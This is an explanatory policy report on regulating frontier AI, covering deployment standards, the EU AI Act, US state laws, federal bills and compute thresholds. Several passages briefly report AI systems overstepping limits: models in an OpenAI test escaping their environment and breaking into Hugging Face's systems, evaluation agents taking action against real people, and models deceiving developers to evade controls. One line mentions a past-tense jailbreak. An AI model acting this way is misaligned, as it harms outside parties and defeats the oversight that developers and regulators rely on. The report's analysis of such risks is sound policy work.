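# Regulating AI systems near AGI or superintelligence: deployment standards and how they are designed

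## What a deployment standard for the most capable AI systems consists of

A deployment standard is a rule that states what a developer must show or do before anyone may use or release an AI system. Medicines and aircraft have had such rules for decades, but those for the most capable AI systems are recent, and much of their content began as company policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, meaning a written policy on dangerous abilities, tests and safeguards. At the start of 2026, only a few jurisdictions had begun to make any of these practices a legal duty.

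More than 100 experts worked on that assessment, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, so its vocabulary is a reasonable common starting point. It is a poor guide to what systems can do now because its evidence stops at December 2025.

### The systems

An AI model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data, rather than having engineers write it by hand. Training adjusts billions or trillions of internal numbers, called parameters or "weights". An AI system is the model plus whatever surrounds it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface and web access. The distinction matters for rules because a developer can change what the system can do without changing the model.

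Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It appeals to lawmakers largely because developers can calculate it from their chips and how long they run, before anyone has tested the model.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the term "a moving relative benchmark" because a model drops out of the category when better ones appear. Statutes usually set a fixed threshold of training compute instead, which does not change as models improve.

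Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that roughly matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed test for it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) offers one of the more testable definitions. It compares AI systems with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests them with the batteries that psychologists use on people. The systems it examined in 2025 did not pass because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, the definition requires parity across the whole range of abilities and they had serious gaps, including in long-term memory. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. A regulator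 who wrote "AGI" into a rule today would have to take a side in this dispute, and a company could try to escape the rule by arguing for the other.

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Bengio and colleagues define AGI in their glossary but not superintelligence, so anyone who wants to ban it has to define it first.

AI systems in late 2026 are strong but uneven. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that AI research needs, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models are stronger at coding, where a computer can check the answer, than at tasks that call for judgment.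 It reports that when METR, the nonprofit that tested them, had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. It might test whether the model can break into a company network, whether it would do so without being asked, or whether its safeguards hold when a criminal asks. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a rule that merely requires "evaluations" leaves much unspecified.

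### Developing, using and releasing a model

Developing a model means training and refining it. Internal use is the developer's own use of the model, before a public release or with no release planned, including to help build later models. Release means giving outsiders access. A company can keep the model on its own servers and answer customers' requests, which lets it change or withdraw the model later. Or it can make the model open-weight by publishing the weights for download, after which nobody can recall it.

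AI systems can be dangerous before they are released. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, 2026). One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

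Internal use is also hard to see from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic, a leading developer. The evaluators could publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

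### Three kinds of harm

Regulators usually sort the possible harms into three categories, which Bengio and colleagues call malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Australia's Department of Industry uses the same categories in *International AI safety report 2026*. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and loss of control, which is the malfunction that matters most for frontier rules.

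Misuse is deliberate harm by a person with an AI system's help. Biological weapons are the example that has shaped policy most. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. Much of the argument over deployment standards is about whether developers should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, or should be free to release it unless there is proof that it is dangerous.

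Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree widely about this risk. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities. The Hugging Face break-in was a related but small and recoverable incident. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from it, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and its own security team stopped the intrusion. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes agents in one of its own cyber tests that went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. It counts this as one of several such incidents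 across the sector.

The remaining kind of harm comes from wide use of AI across society and can occur without criminal use or a malfunction. Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. They call harms of this kind "systemic risks", a term the European Union's AI Act uses differently, for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. A deployment standard for a single model is a weak tool against this kind of harm, though it suits misuse and loss of control far better. If a regulator holds back one model, employers can buy another, and the effect on early-career writers is much the same.

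### The six parts

A complete standard answers six questions.

1. Whom does the rule cover? A coverage trigger is a measurable fact, such as training compute or company spending, that brings a model or developer under the rule. A company has to be able to establish it before any testing, because it settles who must test.
2. Which abilities bring extra duties? A capability threshold is a level of a dangerous ability at which further safeguards become due. An example would be the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen.
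3. What tests must the developer run? The rule can name them, or it can set how hard testers must work to draw out a model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. It can also require an independent verifier, an outside body with a licence or government approval to check the developer's claims.
4. How much risk is acceptable? A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe harm may be. The developer may have to argue that it stays within the limit in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.
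5. What conditions attach to use? Typical ones are checks on customers, monitoring, protection of the weights against theft, and limits on what the developer's own staff may do with the model.
6. Who may stop it? A regulator might have to approve each release, or have a fixed time in which to object, or hold only the power to issue an emergency order, a temporary suspension because of imminent danger. Governments also improvise: in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models out of public access.

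A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a risk threshold concerns the harm that could result. If a model can write working attacks on common software, the risk is far greater when anyone can download its weights than when only fifty vetted security teams have access, even though its capability is the same. A rule with only a capability threshold treats the two cases alike unless its conditions distinguish them.

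A standard that leaves out one of these parts becomes a different kind of rule. Without a power to stop anything, the other five amount to a duty to report, backed by whatever fines apply. If the standard sets no limit on risk, the regulator receives test results but has nothing to compare them with.

In this example, the model, Osprey, the rule and all the numbers are invented. The rule covers any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and Osprey's training used $4 \times 10^{26}$, so Osprey is covered. The rule's capability threshold for hacking is breaking into a defended company network without human help. The developer and an outside laboratory test this on a simulated network with Osprey's refusals switched off, and Osprey succeeds in six runs out of ten, so the extra duties apply. The rule allows at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that does a billion dollars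 of damage. In the safety case, the estimated chance is 1 in 800 if the public has access and 1 in 20,000 if only vetted security teams do. The developer therefore gives access only to vetted teams, who cannot download the weights, and logs every session, including those of its own staff. The regulator has 30 days to object and does not. Four months later, someone uses a customer's stolen account to attack a hospital, and the regulator suspends access until the developer repairs its identity checks.

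The two probabilities are the least realistic part of that story. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, so a real developer would have trouble defending 1 in 800 against a critic who said 1 in 80.

### Why ordinary product approval does not transfer directly

The obvious precedent is medicine, where a company may not sell a drug until a regulator agrees that it is safe and effective. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval regulation for frontier AI should be seriously considered, with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as one precedent, but that several preparatory steps should come first. It also reports that the FDA had by then approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, so software that learns from data can go through ordinary product approval. But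 each of those devices has a stated medical purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks.

Drug trials test a compound for the specific condition and dose for which the company wants to sell it. An AI model, by contrast, may be used in a hospital, a bank and a classroom at the same time, by customers the developer has never met. Bengio and colleagues conclude that this diversity makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every failure. In one of their examples, researchers got past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A fault in a widely used model also affects every application built on it at once.

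An aircraft designer can calculate a plane's range and load before it is built, but an AI developer often cannot predict which particular abilities a new model will have. The developer can expect more training compute to make the model better overall, but learns of particular abilities by testing the finished model. Developers may therefore discover a dangerous ability only after they have built the model that has it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had advanced hacking abilities. The US president's executive order on frontier models followed in June, and according to the Center for American Progress, Mythos prompted it.

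Unlike a drug tablet, an AI model can also change after approval. Its abilities shift when someone connects it to new tools, lets it compute for longer on each answer, or trains it further. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, further training to make models sound warm and empathetic raised their error rate by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the errors included unsafe medical advice. The altered models scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable ones, so a regulator who re-ran only those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

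None of these differences is absolute. Doctors prescribe drugs for purposes no regulator approved, and rare side effects come to light only after years of sale. Medicines regulators handle these problems through monitoring and recalls, which can also be used for AI models that stay on the developer's servers. Long trials are less suited to AI, because a drug can wait years for its trials to finish but a frontier model may be out of date within months. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, written for the United Nations, warns that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. To be meaningful, an approval would have to cover a specific version of a model, with specific tools and a specific group of users, and the developer would have to seek approval again when any of those changed.

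## What laws in force and the leading bills require

As of December 2026, a company that releases a frontier model must follow safety rules in the European Union and California, and from 1 January 2027 in New York as well. Congress has passed no federal equivalent. The president's June executive order created only a voluntary arrangement for sharing models with the government before release, and the proposals in Congress range from a full bill to an outline.

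### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The rules began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The heavier duties concern models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the figure in the American laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below that line. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to:

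- evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against attack

The Act does not specify how thorough the tests must be or how much risk may remain. Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A developer that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't must show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

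Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework that covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the model, including test results and the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The chapter also sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as theft of the weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as injury to health.

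These duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and information from a developer, and to evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, with access to the model and, if necessary, its source code. It can also require the developer to fix a breach, reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

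The Act lets a developer release a model without waiting for permission. The developer sends its report to the AI Office and releases the model, and the Commission can act afterwards if it finds a problem. Acting after release works for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for an open-weight one.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are so similar to it that *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats the three as one emerging framework. All three cover general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and put most duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They address catastrophic risk, which California defines as the risk that a model materially contributes to a single incident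 that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company sets and applies its thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, protects the model weights, and decides on release and internal use. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report covering the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. California also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular nonpublic summaries of the catastrophic risk from their own use of their models.

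The state laws differ more on incident reporting. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois set the ordinary deadline at 72 hours.

The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. In California, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported an injury from the July break-in at Hugging Face, so that part of the definition would not have covered it. A separate part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over whether the break-in met that description. A company that lost control of a model, which then attacked another company, could therefore plausibly argue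 that California law did not require it to report the incident.

Penalties in California go up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations, and both also require large developers to keep up-to-date ownership filings with a state agency. Of the three, only SB 315 requires independent audits. The Future of Privacy Forum also notes that California and Illinois require developers to tell employees about their whistleblower rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns.

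These fines are small for a large developer. A $1 million fine is 0.0025% of $40 billion in revenue, though a state could allege several violations at once. The laws probably influence developers more through publicity and the legal risk of breaking a published promise.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 was still awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote about it. Rep. Lori Trahan's office later explained a federal bill in its *Section-by-Section Summary*, which lists SB 315 as a state statute alongside the RAISE Act and SB 53.

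### China and the United Kingdom

Under interim measures in force since August 2023, China requires companies to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. This is closer to prior approval than anything in the EU or the United States, but much of the assessment concerns what the service might generate, including politically forbidden content. The measures do not cover a model that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public in China.

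The United Kingdom has no statute for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers and has no legal power to hold back a release.

### The proposals in Congress

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would put most of the state framework into federal law, add licensed outside verifiers, and suspend state laws on model development for three years. It also covers workforce training, cybersecurity and research funding. LawAI, a legal research institute, called it a bipartisan compromise that "everyone hates" and argued that Congress should not pass it as written. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected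 that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Seven weeks later Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. The bill drops the workforce and research programmes and sets national rules for frontier developers in three tiers, with heavier duties for those that earn and spend more.

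The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is also stricter than the June draft in several places. It cuts the ordinary deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. Like the June draft, it counts loss of control as an incident even if no one is harmed, and it adds cases where a model deceives its own developer. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders. The July text is weaker in one respect, because it drops the June draft's rule that any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures is a reportable incident.

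On 19 November, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated version of the bill, with the full text to follow, according to her announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Don Beyer (D-VA) published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties, and create a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the legislative text (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

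Senate negotiators considered a different approach in September. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, cited anonymous aides and a lobbyist who said the draft would create a "duty of care". Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could ask federal courts to block a release. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. Courts could use the duty of care to judge a company's precautions even if the company had fully followed its own framework.

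On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce their AI safety bill as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether a bill would appear before the November election. The draft therefore had no formal sponsors or bill number.

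The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, which leaves little time to pass any of these proposals. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so H.R. 9925 would then have to be reintroduced under a new number.

The table sets out the enacted laws and the two federal proposals with published text.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside check on the developer | Deadline for incident reports | Largest ordinary fine |
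|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Commission may evaluate the model | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | None required | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 | None required | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations |
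| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026; Trahan's office lists it as a statute | Independent audit | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Licensed verifier for large developers | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Introduced 23 July 2026; under revision | Yearly audit for large developers; licensed verifier for very large ones | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation per day |

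### A floor or a ceiling for the states

Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. Congress has fought more over preemption than over what developers should have to do.

Congress's first attempt to preempt state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption have since paired it with federal rules. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft national framework that would override at least some state laws. House Democrats introduced an opposing bill, GUARDRAILS, the same day, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026)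 reports that the September Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June would have stopped states from enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model, but many laws regulate development and use together. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law. States could probably still enforce it if it governed only how companies offer chatbots to the public, but this is much less clear if it also required changes to how they train or test the model before release.

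The FRONTIER Act replaces that line with a list of three subjects. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside auditing, incident reports, or disclosures about catastrophic risk. They would keep their general laws, their rules on how businesses use AI, their protections for children, and control over what their own agencies buy. Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws.

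Supporters welcomed the change, including Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI developers, who praised the "narrower preemption" in comments published by Capitol Releases. The July text's preemption covers less subject matter than the June draft's, but it has no end date, while the June draft's would have ended after three years.

The case for a ceiling is that a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere. If each state writes its own rules, the company has to satisfy all of them, and in practice the strictest state sets the rules for the whole country. Obernolte argues that Congress must keep up with the technology "without undermining American innovation", and that his bill would give developers clear rules.

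This argument is weak as a complaint about today's frontier laws, because the three state laws share most of their definitions and duties. A developer could probably satisfy all three by reporting incidents within 72 hours, hiring an auditor for Illinois and keeping its ownership filings current. The argument is stronger as a forecast, since nothing obliges states that legislate later to copy California.

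Supporters of a federal floor argue from the fact that states have legislated and Congress has not. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many allies, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote to Senate leaders. They urged Congress not to eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Her Republican cosponsor, Maloy, also wants Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards, so the dispute does not divide neatly by party.

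The states' record supports this side. California passed a law with a 15-day deadline and no mandatory audit. New York adopted most of it but shortened the deadline, and Illinois then added the audit, all in less than a year. A permanent ceiling in 2025 would have prevented the New York and Illinois changes, and Congress would probably not have made them itself.

Whether federal preemption is worthwhile depends largely on what the states would get in return. LawAI opposed the June draft but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The FRONTIER Act moves in that direction. Its minimum requirements for frameworks and its emergency powers go beyond anything in SB 53, and state attorneys general could sue to enforce its reporting and auditing rules. If it replaced the state laws now, most of the largest developers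 would face stricter duties. Preemption would do harm later if the federal rules became outdated and Congress was slow to update them.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

The enacted laws mostly require developers to write, publish and follow safety rules. They seldom set a level of safety that a model has to reach.

Suppose two hypothetical companies are covered by SB 53. The first promises not to release any model that gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. It misreads a test and releases such a model, which breaks its own framework, so California can fine it. The second company's framework allows release if the model refuses most requests for such help. Its model refuses 60% of them, and the company publishes that figure and releases the model. The second company has followed its framework even though its product may be more dangerous than the first company's,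 so a cautious lawyer at either company would advise promising less.

Publication puts some pressure on the second company. Journalists, customers and rival developers can read a lax framework, and a court might treat it as evidence of negligence after an accident. Developers also know more about their models than legislators do, and a fixed test written into a statute in 2025 could have been useless by 2026. But publication creates pressure only if outsiders can tell a weak framework from a strong one, and the companies hold most of the evidence outsiders would need to do that.

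Legislatures in California and New York have tried to go further. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's RAISE Act contained a similar prohibition when the legislature passed it in June 2025, but later amendments removed that provision.

The EU AI Act comes closest to a substantive requirement. It requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them, and the Commission can reject their judgment and order a model off the market. But the Act sets no numerical limit on risk, and the Code of Practice has each developer propose its own criteria for acceptable risk.

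## Which models and companies a rule should cover

A coverage trigger determines which models and companies a regulator has to look at. It picks out many harmless cases and misses some dangerous ones, and the real inspection comes afterwards. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls training compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* observes that industry and government mostly agree that rules should single out the most advanced systems. Choosing what to measure to identify those systems is harder.

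A rule that covers a harmless model requires some testing and paperwork from its developer and takes up the regulator's time, but a rule that misses a dangerous model may let it be released without any outside scrutiny. This is a reason to set the threshold low, as long as the duties that come with it are light.

### Estimating training compute

For most language models, training compute is roughly

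$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, the fragments of words that the model learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes six.

Training a model with $4 \times 10^{11}$ parameters on $4 \times 10^{13}$ tokens takes $6 \times 4 \times 10^{11} \times 4 \times 10^{13} = 9.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That is almost ten times the EU threshold of $10^{25}$ but 4% below the US threshold of $10^{26}$. Training on 5% more text would put the model over the US threshold too, so a developer could avoid US coverage by stopping slightly early, with very little loss of ability.

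Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these $N$ should be the number in use. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, and 15.5 trillion training tokens. The formula gives about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Using the full trillion parameters would give $9.3 \times 10^{25}$, about 31 times too many. The American laws avoid this error by counting the operations a developer actually performs.

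### Why lawmakers chose compute, and how many models it covers

Compute is known before training starts, and *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes several other advantages of using it as a trigger. For a given type of model, compute correlates strongly with ability, and it is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. A compute threshold also exempts small developers automatically, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Runs of that size are hard to hide because they use so many chips. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could follow the few companies with such resources and roughly predict what their next models could do.

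In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the large initial training run. Developers usually refine a model with further training, but Heim and Koessler thought it impractical to measure again after every adjustment.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many models now exceed each threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, has identified 33 models above $10^{25}$ operations and another 22 that might be. Its list stops in mid-2025, so the true number is certainly higher. Its estimates place xAI's Grok-3 above $10^{26}$ and, less certainly, Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Those three are probably a small part of the total. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above $10^{26}$ by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to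 80, and more than 200 by 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold by the end of 2028.

The count is poor because leading companies rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Where Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An outsider who used this method to estimate a model's compute at $9.6 \times 10^{25}$ could not tell whether the model was above or below the American threshold. A regulator therefore needs the developer's own records and a way to check them.

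### How capable models stay under the line

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, expected fixed compute thresholds to fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her 2024 argument that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Developments since then mostly support her, though researchers disagree about how quickly the thresholds are becoming less useful.

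Better algorithms and training data let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that took $10^{26}$ operations will take $10^{26} / 3^2 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}$ two years later, a ninth of the American threshold. About five weeks after that, the compute needed will fall below the EU's threshold as well.

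Until recently, a common estimate was that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that it halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached about threefold from the falling price of using open models. Newer estimates are higher and very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year and an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, puts the figure at about sixtyfold.

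The table shows what each rate would do to an ability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's 2026 range | $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress*; close to Epoch AI's 2024 finding | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's 2026 best guess | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ |
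| 60-fold | MIRI | $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ |

These estimates partly measure different things. MIRI tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least training compute, while Epoch AI's 2024 work fitted a trend to 231 models. MIRI's approach is arguably more relevant to setting a threshold, because a single dangerous model below the threshold is enough to cause harm. But it is also noisier, and Ho points out that trends fitted to a handful of models have produced rates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. Progress is also hard to measure because few benchmarks can be used to compare an old model with a new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that most become too easy within years or even months.

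Ho also describes evidence that large training runs gain the most from better algorithms. In one set of experiments, replacing an older network design with a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Those experiments stopped at $10^{18}$, far below the scale of a frontier model. If the pattern continues at larger scales, developers with few chips benefit less from new algorithms than the largest developers do. That would delay the point that *The Closing Window* (2026) warns about, when one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and rules based on compute stop working.

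Some capable models already fall below both compute thresholds. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ and gives it 148 on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, scores 150 with an estimated $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, and Grok 4, from July 2025, scores 147 with about $5 \times 10^{26}$. The three scores are within the index's margin of error, but Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute and a ninetieth of Grok 4's. The compute estimates for the two American models are speculative, and a good benchmark score does not establish a dangerous ability. Newer models also score higher, with GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Still, Kimi K2.5 roughly matched the American flagships of six months earlier,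 anyone can download it, and it would not meet even the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, can save even more compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities using 3% of the teacher's compute. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, a commentary from July 2026, attributes part of the ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to distillation from Anthropic's Claude, though nowhere near all of it.

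The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, does not mention the compute used to train a teacher model. Adding that compute to the student model's total would be fair but difficult, because Moonshot would have to report how much compute was used to train Claude, which only Anthropic knows.

Reinforcement learning is another way to get more ability from a smaller model. The model practises tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and applied it to a smaller model. As a result, GPT-5 probably needed less compute than GPT-4.5, yet Bengio and colleagues report that it did better on a range of benchmarks.

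The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. The model in the worked example would cross the American threshold after reinforcement learning equal to about 5% of its pre-training compute. Under Heim and Koessler's 2024 recommendation, it would never cross. But counting all training doesn't help with a model whose total compute stays low. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, OpenAI's flagship had used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP when it was released.

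Finally, a model can do better after training if it computes for longer on each question, for example by writing out long reasoning or drafting many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to this kind of computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that it would be prudent to include it in any measure of performance. This computation would be an awkward trigger for coverage, because the amount varies from one question to the next and customers partly decide it after release. De Mooy raises a similar difficulty about groups of AI agents that call on each other and share tools, since the compute behind any one agent is a poor guide to what the group can do.

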